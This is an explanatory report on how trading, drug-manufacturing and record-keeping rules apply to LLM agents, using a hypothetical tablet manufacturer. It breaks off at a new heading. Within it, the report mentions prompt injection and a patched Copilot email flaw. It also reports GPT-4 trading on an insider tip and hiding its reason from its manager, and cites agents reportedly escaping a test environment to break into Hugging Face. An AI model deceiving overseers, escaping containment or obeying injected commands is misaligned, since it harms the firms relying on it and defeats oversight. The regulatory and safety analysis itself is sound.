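# Applying existing record-keeping and kill-switch rules to LLM agents

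## What the existing rules do and how an LLM agent differs from the systems they were written for

Several industries already have rules for limiting automated systems, stopping them and keeping records of what they do. Stockbrokers must check orders automatically before the orders reach an exchange, and EU trading firms must be able to cancel an algorithm's open orders at once. Medicine manufacturers must show that their software works as intended and must keep a trustworthy history of changes to production records. Any firm that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting possible evidence. Regulators and courts developed these rules for paper files, databases and conventional programs. Firms now give some of the same work to agents built on large language models (LLMs) and must work out how the rules apply to these agents.

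Regulators have begun to apply existing rules to AI agents. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI, the first such citation according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The company had used AI agents to generate drug specifications, procedures and master production records, the documents that set out how to make each product. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) named the company as Purolea Cosmetics Lab and reported that FDA objected to inadequate quality control oversight. FDA based the citation on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines.

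### What an LLM agent is

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can answer a question about purchasing but cannot buy anything. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent works towards a goal over many steps, and those steps have side effects, while a model that gives a single reply keeps no lasting goal and does not act directly on other systems.

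The agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text called the context, which holds the instructions, the task, any documents retrieved so far and a list of the available tools. The model processes the context and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email, place an order or change a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or something outside the model stops it.

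A hypothetical medicine manufacturer makes tablets in the EU and sells them there and in the United States. It uses an LLM agent to order raw materials, draft reports on production deviations (departures from the approved way of making a batch) and email suppliers. The agent can spend up to €50,000 per order. One morning it queries the stock system and finds that lactose, the filler in the tablets, is running low. It looks up the approved suppliers, emails one for a price, reads the reply and orders 12,000 kilograms at €3 per kilogram, or €36,000 in total. No employee approves the individual steps, and no programmer has specified the sequence. If the supplier were out of stock, the agent might try another supplier, order a smaller quantity or ask a member of staff.

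Most agents also have a memory, made up of notes saved during one task that the software adds to the context of a later one. If the purchasing agent saves a note that a supplier delivers late, that note can affect orders months later. An agent may also pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other model instances with their own instructions and context. One sub-agent might collect the temperature logs for a deviation report while another drafts the text.

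The model usually runs on another company's computers. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent, here the manufacturer, and the provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent. At each turn of the loop, the manufacturer's software sends the context to the provider and gets text back. The manufacturer can read what it sent and received, but it cannot inspect the model's internals, and it depends on the provider to tell it when the model changes.

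Whatever the agent reads, including email from strangers, enters the same context as its instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a document or message, a technique called prompt injection. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. An agent that handles supplier correspondence and has access to a purchasing system is open to the same kind of attack.

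### Three bodies of rules and the harms behind them

The trading rules address speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices the fault for two minutes, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cited 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, as an example of how quickly markets could move. Some brokers at the time let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier without any checks.

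The SEC responded by requiring pre-trade controls, automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches a market. A trader can override a soft block, which only gives a warning, but not a hard block, which stops the order. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, includes testing whether hard blocks work. EU law requires pre-trade controls too, along with a kill switch. The term usually means a way to halt an automated system at once, but the EU rules define "kill functionality" more narrowly, as cancelling unexecuted orders.

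These rules don't bind the invented manufacturer when it buys lactose. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) sets out the EU definition of algorithmic trading, which covers trading in financial instruments where an algorithm automatically determines the parameters of an order. The manufacturer's agent determines a quantity and a price, but lactose is not a financial instrument. The firm can still borrow the design of the trading rules. Its equivalent of a pre-trade control would be a pre-action check, which runs outside the model and must approve a tool call before it takes effect. For example, the purchasing system could impose a hard block by rejecting any order above the €50,000 limit, whatever text the model had produced.

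The medicine rules do bind the manufacturer, and they are meant to guard against false records that nobody can detect. In 1991 drug companies met with FDA to ask how they could stop using paper records, which eventually led to a regulation known as Part 11. FDA explained its concern in the preamble, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). A person who corrects a paper record crosses out the old entry and leaves it legible, and a forger tends to leave traces. But someone can change a database entry in a way that destroys the original and leaves no evidence of the change.

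A manufacturer uses its records to decide whether a batch is fit to sell, so an error in such a record can harm patients. GMP sets minimum requirements to assure a drug's safety, identity, strength, quality and purity, and FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) ties the reliability of data directly to that purpose. (The C in "CGMP", the American abbreviation, stands for "current".) FDA issued the guidance after its inspectors found a growing number of violations involving data.

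Audit trails and validation are the two remedies that matter most for agents. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted something, and the person or system it tracks cannot alter it. FDA wanted software to write the trail automatically so that the person entering the data would not also keep the history. Validation is documented evidence that a system does what it is meant to do. The firm produces this evidence before using the system and renews it after changes. FDA expects validation for the particular task as well as for the software in general, so a manufacturer that has tested its production software still has to show that a given set of batch instructions contains the right calculations.

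The law on keeping and preserving records applies far beyond these two industries and is meant to prevent the loss of evidence. Part of it sets retention periods, which are how long a firm must keep particular records whether or not anyone has asked for them. Some laws also specify how firms must keep records. For example, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, US broker-dealers with electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an altered or deleted original.

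In the United States, a firm that is in litigation or can reasonably expect it has a separate duty to preserve relevant material, even material it would otherwise have been free to delete. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be evidence. Without one, routine deletion can remove the only account of what happened. The purchasing agent leaves a good deal of material that routine deletion might remove, including contexts, tool calls, results and saved notes.

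### Three assumptions beneath financial oversight

Ren and colleagues argue that the financial rules on algorithms, models and brokers' records rest on three assumptions:

1. The logic behind a decision is written down, and someone can inspect it.
2. The system's state is the firm's own book of positions and cash, which the firm reconciles every day.
3. Once the firm has validated a version of the system, that version responds to identical inputs in the same way until the firm replaces it through a formal change procedure.

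This list is their interpretation and does not appear in any of the rules. It is useful because each assumption fails differently for agents and needs a different fix.

If the manufacturer had used a conventional reordering program, an inspector could open it and find a line that orders 12,000 kilograms of lactose whenever the stock falls below 3,000. The agent has no such line because its choice comes from a model with billions of numerical parameters. Its explanation is more text from the same model and can be false. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers staged the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result does not measure how often it happens in ordinary business use. It does show that an auditor cannot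 treat an agent's stated reason as the written logic on which the rules depend.

The assumption about state fails because agents have memory. A trading firm finds errors by comparing its book with its broker's records. An agent's notes and beliefs also shape its later actions, but neither set of records includes them. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues review, researchers tampered with a trading agent's portfolio ledger and other components one at a time. Small changes grew into extreme concentration in a few positions and large losses without triggering the risk controls, and corrupted memory carried over into later sessions. On a smaller scale, the manufacturer's purchase ledger might match every invoice even though its agent was sending all the orders to one supplier because of a false note that another had lost its approval.

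Repeatability fails for two reasons. First, an agent may act differently on identical inputs even when nothing about it has changed. Ren and colleagues report a study that reran tool-using agents more than 4,700 times on three finance tasks. The most capable models behaved the same way each time in 50 to 96 percent of cases. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 percent accurate, so choosing a model for its consistency would have meant accepting many wrong answers. Second, the provider can update a hosted model, so the firm may no longer be running the version it validated. Better records of model versions would help only with the second problem.

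US banking regulators have not yet addressed this gap. Their new model risk guidance, which replaced the earlier version in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. In the EU, the securities regulator ESMA (2026) briefly discussed AI in a February briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors.

### Which assumptions the medicine rules share

The medicine rules rest most clearly on the third assumption. Part 11, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires validation to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance". A 2025 draft of new EU guidance, a supplement to the GMP guide, is more explicit. *Annex 22*, from the international association of medicine inspectorates PIC/S, covers only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It would keep LLMs out of critical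 applications, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff would remain responsible for checking that an LLM's output is suitable.

That text may change. Responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing LLMs in medicine manufacturing, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026), and the agency was still considering them when it called in experts at the end of June 2026. Minutes from the same month give early 2027 as the planned publication date (EMA, 2026). Much depends for the invented manufacturer on whether drafting a deviation report counts as critical, since the report may be relevant to whether a batch is fit to sell.

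The first assumption holds only partly in medicine. GMP relies heavily on written procedures, and Part 11 requires firms to control the documents that describe how a system operates, including their revision history. But the draft annex accepts some models that learned from training data and whose logic nobody wrote down. The process around these models must be documented, but in place of readable logic the annex calls for tests and for evidence of which features of the data led to a result.

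The second assumption has a looser equivalent in medicine. Under Part 11, the trusted state is the production records themselves, and there is nothing like a daily reconciliation with an outside broker. The basic controls apply to a "closed system", in which the people responsible for the records also control access to the system that holds them. If the purchasing agent's memory sits on the provider's servers and the provider controls access to it, any production records kept there may fall outside that definition. In that case, Part 11 calls for additional measures, such as encryption, to protect the records between their creation and their receipt.

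## Finding out which existing rules already cover an agent

Few existing rules mention LLM agents. Most apply to an activity, such as trading shares, or to a type of record, such as the history of a batch of tablets. A firm can work out which ones cover its agent by asking four questions about each job the agent does:

1. What does the agent decide?
2. Whose records does it create or change: the firm's own working papers, or records that a regulator requires?
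3. Who runs it?
4. In which jurisdiction does it act?

The firm has to go job by job because one agent can do several jobs that fall under different laws. For each job, it starts with the decision involved, because that usually identifies the body of law. For example, US credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the reasons it actually relied on, even if software made the decision. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. They had learned from research on agent security how an attacker might subvert an agent, but this had not prepared them for the legal question of whether they could show what factors had led to each applicant's result. In May 2025, the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its 2023 circular on how the duty to give reasons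 applied to AI, but the duty remained because it is part of the underlying regulation.

### Trading: who or what sets the terms of an order

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm sets order parameters with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, when, at what price and in what quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange or processes completed trades.

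The definition's wording on human intervention can cover an agent even if a trader must approve its orders, according to the EU securities regulator's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026). Suppose an agent proposes to buy 5,000 shares of a company and a trader clicks "approve". This is algorithmic trading because the agent set the quantity. It would fall outside the definition only if a person had determined every parameter.

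ESMA's reading suits the purpose of the rules, which is to control the risks from badly chosen parameters. An order that is ten times too large still reaches the market if a trader approves it. The briefing is not binding, though, and a firm could argue that ESMA gives too little effect to the words "limited or no human intervention".

Software that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity is outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. An LLM that writes research notes for a human trader is therefore outside it. If the firm feeds the same notes into software that chooses how much to buy, the LLM is probably covered, because ESMA's list of covered activities includes machine-learning strategies that influence an algorithm's trading decisions without executing trades.

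ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules and expressly includes machine learning, so a firm would have a weak argument that its LLM is not an algorithm because nobody wrote rules for its choices. ESMA also says that trading algorithms must be testable and controllable, so a firm that claimed its agent was neither would give the regulator a reason to object to the agent rather than exempt it.

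ESMA expects even investment firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls that prevent erroneous orders from reaching a trading venue.

### Medicines: whether another rule requires the record

Part 11, the FDA regulation on electronic records, applies to electronic records that a firm creates, changes, keeps or sends under a requirement in another FDA regulation, which the industry calls the predicate rule. (It also applies to electronic records that firms submit to FDA under the statutes the agency administers.) A manufacturer therefore has to look for the predicate rule first. GMP requires it to record and justify any departure from its written production procedures, so an electronic deviation report falls under Part 11. No FDA rule requires minutes of marketing meetings, so an agent that drafts them creates no Part 11 record.

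Under FDA guidance from 2003, printing the report does not avoid Part 11 if staff still rely on the electronic version to do regulated work.

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide covers computerised systems that a manufacturer uses in GMP work, so the firm asks what the system is used for before it asks about any particular record. The proposed Annex 22 would add limits specific to AI, including the exclusion of LLMs from critical applications.

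### US brokers: rules that apply to any technology

FINRA (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral in its annual oversight report for 2026, meaning that they apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool. It lists supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing as areas the technology can affect. If a broker's LLM agent emails a customer about a fund, the message is still subject to supervision even though no employee wrote it.

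FINRA's report also warns that an agent may act without human approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that a long series of steps can make the outcome hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to place human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

These suggestions do not tell a broker what would be good enough, and FINRA states at the start of the report that they are not new requirements. A broker would not break a rule simply by ignoring one of them, but it could break the existing supervision rule if it let an agent act for customers with nobody watching. That rule requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business.

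### Banks: guidance that leaves agents out

US banks have less direction, because their regulators' new guidance on model risk (the risk of losses from decisions based on models) does not cover agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) explains in a footnote that this is because generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore concludes that the regulators have not exempted agents from their expectations. A bank could not use the footnote to defend a badly controlled agent.

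The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it does cover. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. SR 26-2 describes how to test a model, monitor it and validate one from a vendor that will not share its code or data, but banks lack this detail for agents. A bank could choose to apply the advice to an agent, but it would fit imperfectly because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and an agent may also send emails, move money and change files.

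The regulators have said they will ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not yet done so in July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### The EU AI Act: high-risk uses and later dates

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or assessing people's creditworthiness. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the list is reviewed every year. Making medicines is not on the list either, and Annex I includes the laws on medical devices but not those on medicines.

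Being an agent does not make a system high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because of what it does, and a simpler program that did the same work could be high-risk too. The 2026 amendments do mention agentic AI, but in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready, as the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025. The first of these standards had only just appeared by October 2026, according to an update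 that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption could be short-lived for an agent that runs on a hosted model. Each time the provider released a new version of the model, the firm would have to decide whether the agent's design had changed significantly.

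Some duties already apply to systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems. Since August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must also be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious. An agent that writes to suppliers could fall under this transparency rule even though it is not high-risk.

### Whether existing rules are enough

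In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, warning of a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's announcement, cites a July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke in with stolen credentials. The group wants federal oversight of safety testing and government-led responses to incidents, with public findings, while states keep their own powers over the industry. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this appeal with the federal banking regulators' decision to leave agents out of their guidance. The Bank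 of England has also expressed doubts about current frameworks.

Other officials have argued that existing law already provides much of the protection needed. In August 2024, when the US Treasury was asking for comments on AI in finance, 15 Republican attorneys general sent it a letter (Tennessee Attorney General, 2024). They described consumer protection and antitrust laws as critical protections that they had not hesitated to use against financial firms. They also urged the Treasury to avoid heavy-handed regulation that might stifle innovation, according to Orrick's *State AGs submit response to Treasury RFI on using AI in finance* (2024).

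The two groups were largely addressing different problems. The 2024 letter dealt with uses such as chatbots, credit assessment and fraud detection, where a harmed customer can often rely on consumer law. The 2026 appeal is mainly about how AI developers test and contain their models, which neither consumer law nor the trading and medicine rules were designed to control. Under either proposal, a bank would still lack instructions on how to validate an agent and what to record about it. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, raises a similar problem when it argues that the regulators have left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

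### Who is responsible for a bought-in agent

A firm that buys an agent, or the model inside it, remains responsible for complying with the rules on its own business. In trading, ESMA says an investment firm that uses another company's algorithm is "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. Regulators can inspect and penalise the investment firm, but they may have no direct authority over the software company. If the firm could transfer its responsibility by contract, the regulator might be unable to hold anyone responsible for a faulty order. FDA similarly addressed its warning letter about AI-generated drug specifications to the manufacturer, Purolea.

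The deployer needs information and control to meet this responsibility, and it may have to get both through its contract with the provider. ESMA's expectations for trading firms and FINRA's list of good practices for brokers point to several terms:

- The contract states who will test the system, monitor it and keep each type of record.
- The deployer can review test documents, records and data on how the system performs.
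- The deployer can suspend the agent or stop using it without the provider's consent.
- The provider gives notice before it changes the model. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should make a firm consider new tests, and a deployer can't test a change it doesn't know about.
- The provider protects the deployer's confidential data, does not pass it to unapproved AI tools, and returns or destroys it when the contract ends.

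If a trading firm cannot check a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows it to rely on a contractual promise that the system complies. The firm is still responsible to the regulator if the promise is false. Insurance may not protect the firm either. American Banker reports significant gaps in standard policies' coverage of lawsuits over generative AI.

A firm that buys access to a model on standard terms may not get everything on this list, but it can provide some of it itself. The medicine manufacturer runs the software around its model, so it can stop the agent and log every tool call without the provider's help. If it had bought a complete agent running on the seller's computers, it would depend on the contract for both. It would also need to know whether the seller used another company's model, because that company might handle the manufacturer's data too.

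Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over as its provider. The amended article, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to share technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A firm should look for such a clause before it uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants.

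### Classifying the manufacturer's three jobs

The manufacturer sells its tablets in the EU and the United States, so it has to consider both sets of medicine rules for each of the agent's jobs.

The deviation reports are the easiest to classify. GMP requires them, so Part 11 applies to the electronic versions, and Annex 11 applies to the system that produces them. Part 11 still covers the agent's work even if a quality manager reviews each draft and decides on its conclusions, because the rule applies to creating and changing a record as well as approving it.

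The trading rules do not cover the agent's lactose orders, so only the medicine rules matter for this job. US GMP requires a record of each incoming shipment of ingredients, including the supplier, the quantity and the date, but the purchase order is not on that list. Part 11 therefore covers the receipt record and may not cover the order. Under the EU's GMP guide, manufacturers should also document the purchase of starting materials as part of their quality system. Since the same order has to satisfy both sets of rules, the manufacturer would be wise to treat it as a GMP record.

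Most emails with suppliers are ordinary business correspondence, but some contain information that the manufacturer needs for GMP. For example, a supplier might attach a certificate of analysis, which gives the test results for a delivery. If the manufacturer relies on the certificate when it accepts the lactose, it becomes part of the evidence behind the batch. The manufacturer therefore needs a way to identify such emails and move them into its quality system.

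The AI Act's transparency rule is also relevant to the emails, since a supplier's employee may not realise that an agent is writing them. The provider of the AI system must make this clear. A manufacturer that built its own agent around another company's hosted model may count as the provider. None of the three jobs is a high-risk use under the Act.

### Adding a currency hedge

Suppose the manufacturer gives the agent a fourth job. The firm expects to receive $2 million from US sales in three months, and it will get fewer euros for that money if the dollar falls before then. The agent reads the sales forecast and proposes a forward contract to sell $1.6 million in three months at an exchange rate fixed today. The treasurer approves the proposal.

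The agent set the quantity, so the treasurer's approval would not take this outside ESMA's reading of algorithmic trading. The answer would be different if the agent only reported the expected income and the treasurer worked out how much to sell, when and at what price. ESMA's reasoning suggests that the agent would still have set the quantity if the treasurer copied its figure into an order form.

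The contract must also be a financial instrument, and some currency forwards are not. EU rules exclude certain forwards that help a non-financial company pay or receive payment for identifiable goods. For the exclusion to apply, the parties must actually exchange the currencies, and the contract must not trade on a trading venue. A private contract with the bank, tied to the invoice for one shipment of tablets, might qualify. A contract based on a general sales forecast probably would not.

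If the bank does place the order on a trading venue, the bank carries the main legal burden. A manufacturer that only hedges its own business risks does not usually need authorisation as an investment firm. When one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, ESMA says that if only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with the algorithmic trading rules. Similarly, if the bank gives the manufacturer direct electronic access to the venue, the bank is solely responsible for making sure that the manufacturer's trading complies.

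These rules would still affect the manufacturer through its contract with the bank. To meet its own obligations, the bank would need to know that an agent was sizing the orders, and it could insist on limits, test results and records before accepting the orders. The manufacturer should therefore tell the bank about the agent before the first order.

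## Validating an agent and controlling changes to it

Once a firm knows which rules cover a job, it has to show that the agent can do the job, both before work starts and again after any important change. The medicine rules and the trading rules both require this, but they require different evidence.

### Validation under FDA's rules

Part 11 requires a firm to validate the systems that handle the electronic records it covers. The firm must show that each system performs consistently and can detect invalid or altered records. In its 2003 guidance, FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing this requirement and advised firms to fit their effort to the system's possible effect on product quality, safety and records. It gave a word processor used only to write procedures as an example of software that hardly needs validation. The manufacturer's agent also produces text when it drafts a deviation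 report, but unlike a word processor, it decides which temperature readings to leave out.

FDA's discretion does not cover the duties in its other rules. US GMP requires a manufacturer to check its computers' inputs and outputs for accuracy, and the amount of checking depends on how complex and reliable the system is. This requirement suits an agent fairly well because it does not assume a particular kind of software and calls for more checking when the software is less reliable.

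FDA's most recent general advice is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalised in September 2025 for makers of medical devices. Under this guidance, a firm states what each software function is for, asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, and chooses its tests accordingly. A risky function may need scripted tests with expected results written in advance, while testers can explore a less risky one freely. A tablet manufacturer is outside this guidance but can borrow the method. An agent's functions are hard to separate, however. The same model chooses the supplier and words the email, so text that arrives during one task can cause a fault in the other.

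Purolea, the company FDA cited in April 2026, had relied on AI agents to learn what the rules required. According to Axendia (2026), which quotes the letter, inspectors found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Earlier FDA warning letters about AI had dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

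Software testing alone might not have prevented this. The agent could have scored well on every document it wrote, because its fault was failing to mention a duty. A reviewer who knew GMP would have noticed the omission. FDA expects authorised staff to review and clear AI-generated documents before a firm uses them in GMP work, according to the law firm AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*. Because the agent might also leave out requirements for its own validation, the manufacturer should not let it write the list.

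### Tests for trading algorithms

EU trading firms have a more specific list of tests in RTS 6, the technical standard on algorithmic trading under MiFID II. Conformance tests check that an algorithm exchanges orders and market data correctly with a trading venue's systems. Firms must also run scenario analyses, and stress tests of whether their systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that doubling trades is harder to simulate than doubling messages, because a trade runs from the creation of the order to processing after execution, so for trades it asks for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope.

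These tests also apply to an LLM agent, but the agent's speed depends on the provider's computers, and providers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. An agent that works well on a normal day may stall at double the volume, possibly with half its orders placed. The firm needs the provider's agreement to run the test at full load.

Firms must validate each trading strategy as well as each algorithm. ESMA describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces observable trading behaviour. It warns against treating many instruments and venues as one strategy, and against claiming thousands of separate ones. A conventional algorithm usually has its objective built in. An LLM agent told to "make money in European shares" could act as a market maker in the morning and bet on price trends in the afternoon, and testing one strategy would provide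 no evidence about the other. The firm would have to give the agent a narrower objective before it could test its strategy.

Every year the firm must also assess itself against RTS 6 and issue a validation report. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article. The risk management function has primary responsibility, internal audit (if the firm has one) reviews the result, and senior management approves it. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA tells national supervisors to look at how firms account for their use of AI in the self-assessment.

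### What the draft Annex 22 requires

The EU's draft Annex 22 contains the most detailed validation rules for AI in these fields, although it would keep LLMs out of critical work. It covers static models, whose parameters do not change during use, and requires them to give identical outputs for identical inputs.

The draft suits models such as a camera system that rejects chipped tablets. Before testing starts, an expert in the process approves a description of the system's intended use and of all the inputs it may receive, including rare ones. The firm divides these inputs into subgroups where relevant, perhaps by tablet colour or type of defect. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, such as the share of chipped tablets the camera must catch. These must be at least as high as the performance of the process the camera replaces, so if human inspectors catch 97% of chipped tablets,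 the camera must catch at least 97%.

The test data must cover every subgroup in large enough numbers for statistical confidence, and the firm must verify the labels. The firm must test on data that nobody used to develop the model. Staff who have seen the test data may not train the same model unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't. The draft advises against using generative AI to make test data, a common shortcut in agent testing. During testing, the system records which features led to each decision and, where applicable, the model's confidence. The firm also considers whether the model should label very uncertain cases "undecided". Once the model is in use, the firm monitors its performance and checks that the inputs still resemble the test data.

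The draft never uses the word "agent", but Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, concludes that the draft's definitions would still cover most agents. An agent built on an LLM is generative, one that adapts during use is dynamic, and one that can take different paths through the same task is probabilistic.

The manufacturer could apply these steps voluntarily in a non-critical use, but several would be hard to carry out for its agent. The agent's input varies more than the camera's images of tablets under a lamp, because suppliers can write whatever they choose. Drapeau adds that an LLM can assign high probability to a false sentence, so a confidence threshold may not stop it. The requirement to match the old process would also be hard to check, because most organisations have never measured the error rate of the staff whose work they want to automate.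 The manufacturer would need to count the mistakes in a year or two of past purchase orders.

### Objections to the draft and its present status

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA (2026). A major theme was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies outright. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many respondents wanted the limits to depend on how critical the task is, what the model is for and what controls are in place. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for a way to use LLMs in critical applications.

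EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about guardrails, the checks around a model that are supposed to block or flag bad output. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked the experts how guardrails could stay effective when the underlying model changes, what test results would justify relying on them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave the most time, 75 minutes, to validation and lifecycle management. Trade and professional associations supplied the lead speaker for every topic, so the open day probably leaned towards the industry's view. The regulators drafting the annex reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day.

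Drapeau thinks the workshop suggests that EMA may soften the exclusion, but he presents this as his own reading, and no regulator has committed to it. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final texts of Annex 22 and the revised Annex 11 to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. This fits the early 2027 publication date in EMA's June minutes. On 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a draft. Annex 11 had further to go. By April, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on it but still had to review them in detail.

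Until the new texts take effect, manufacturers work under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which requires validation and controlled changes but has no specific rules for machine learning. The manufacturer can therefore start using its agent before Annex 22 is final. Using the agent for anything critical would be risky, because European inspectors helped write the draft and already know what they would object to.

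### Whether identical outputs are the right test

Testing is much simpler when a model always gives the same answer to the same input, because one run of a test case settles that case until the model changes. When answers vary, one run is only a sample. An inspector can also rerun a deterministic system to see what it did on a given day.

An LLM's answers to the same prompt vary partly by design. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A firm can often set the software to always take the most probable piece, but small differences remain, because servers process requests in groups and the size of the group affects how numbers are rounded. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model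 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers were the same.

A manufacturer that ran an open model on its own computers could therefore satisfy the draft's wording on static models and identical outputs, but the draft would still exclude the model because it is an LLM. If the reason for the exclusion is variability, the exclusion is too broad. A better reason would be that nobody can describe all the inputs an LLM may receive or predict how it will respond to small differences between them. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input might order 12,000 kilograms when a supplier writes "in stock" and 1,200 when the supplier writes "available now".

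Repeatable agents can also be inaccurate. In the finance reruns, the small models were consistent but usually wrong. Few researchers have measured repeatability in trading agents. Of the ten kinds of evidence that Ren and colleagues looked for in studies of these agents, reruns on identical inputs were the least common.

Longer tasks are harder to reproduce. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 90% chance of coming out the same way on a rerun, the whole run has about a 12% chance of repeating (0.9^20). At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A 95% chance would require each step to repeat about 99.7% of the time.

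In a real run, later steps depend on earlier ones. Once the agent has emailed a different supplier, everything after that happens in a different context, so one early difference can lead to many more. But different paths can also lead to the same result. The agent might check two suppliers in the opposite order and still buy the same lactose at the same price. The manufacturer should measure differences in both the path and the result, because a buyer cares about the final order, but an investigator reconstructing a run also needs the path.

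### Statistical acceptance tests

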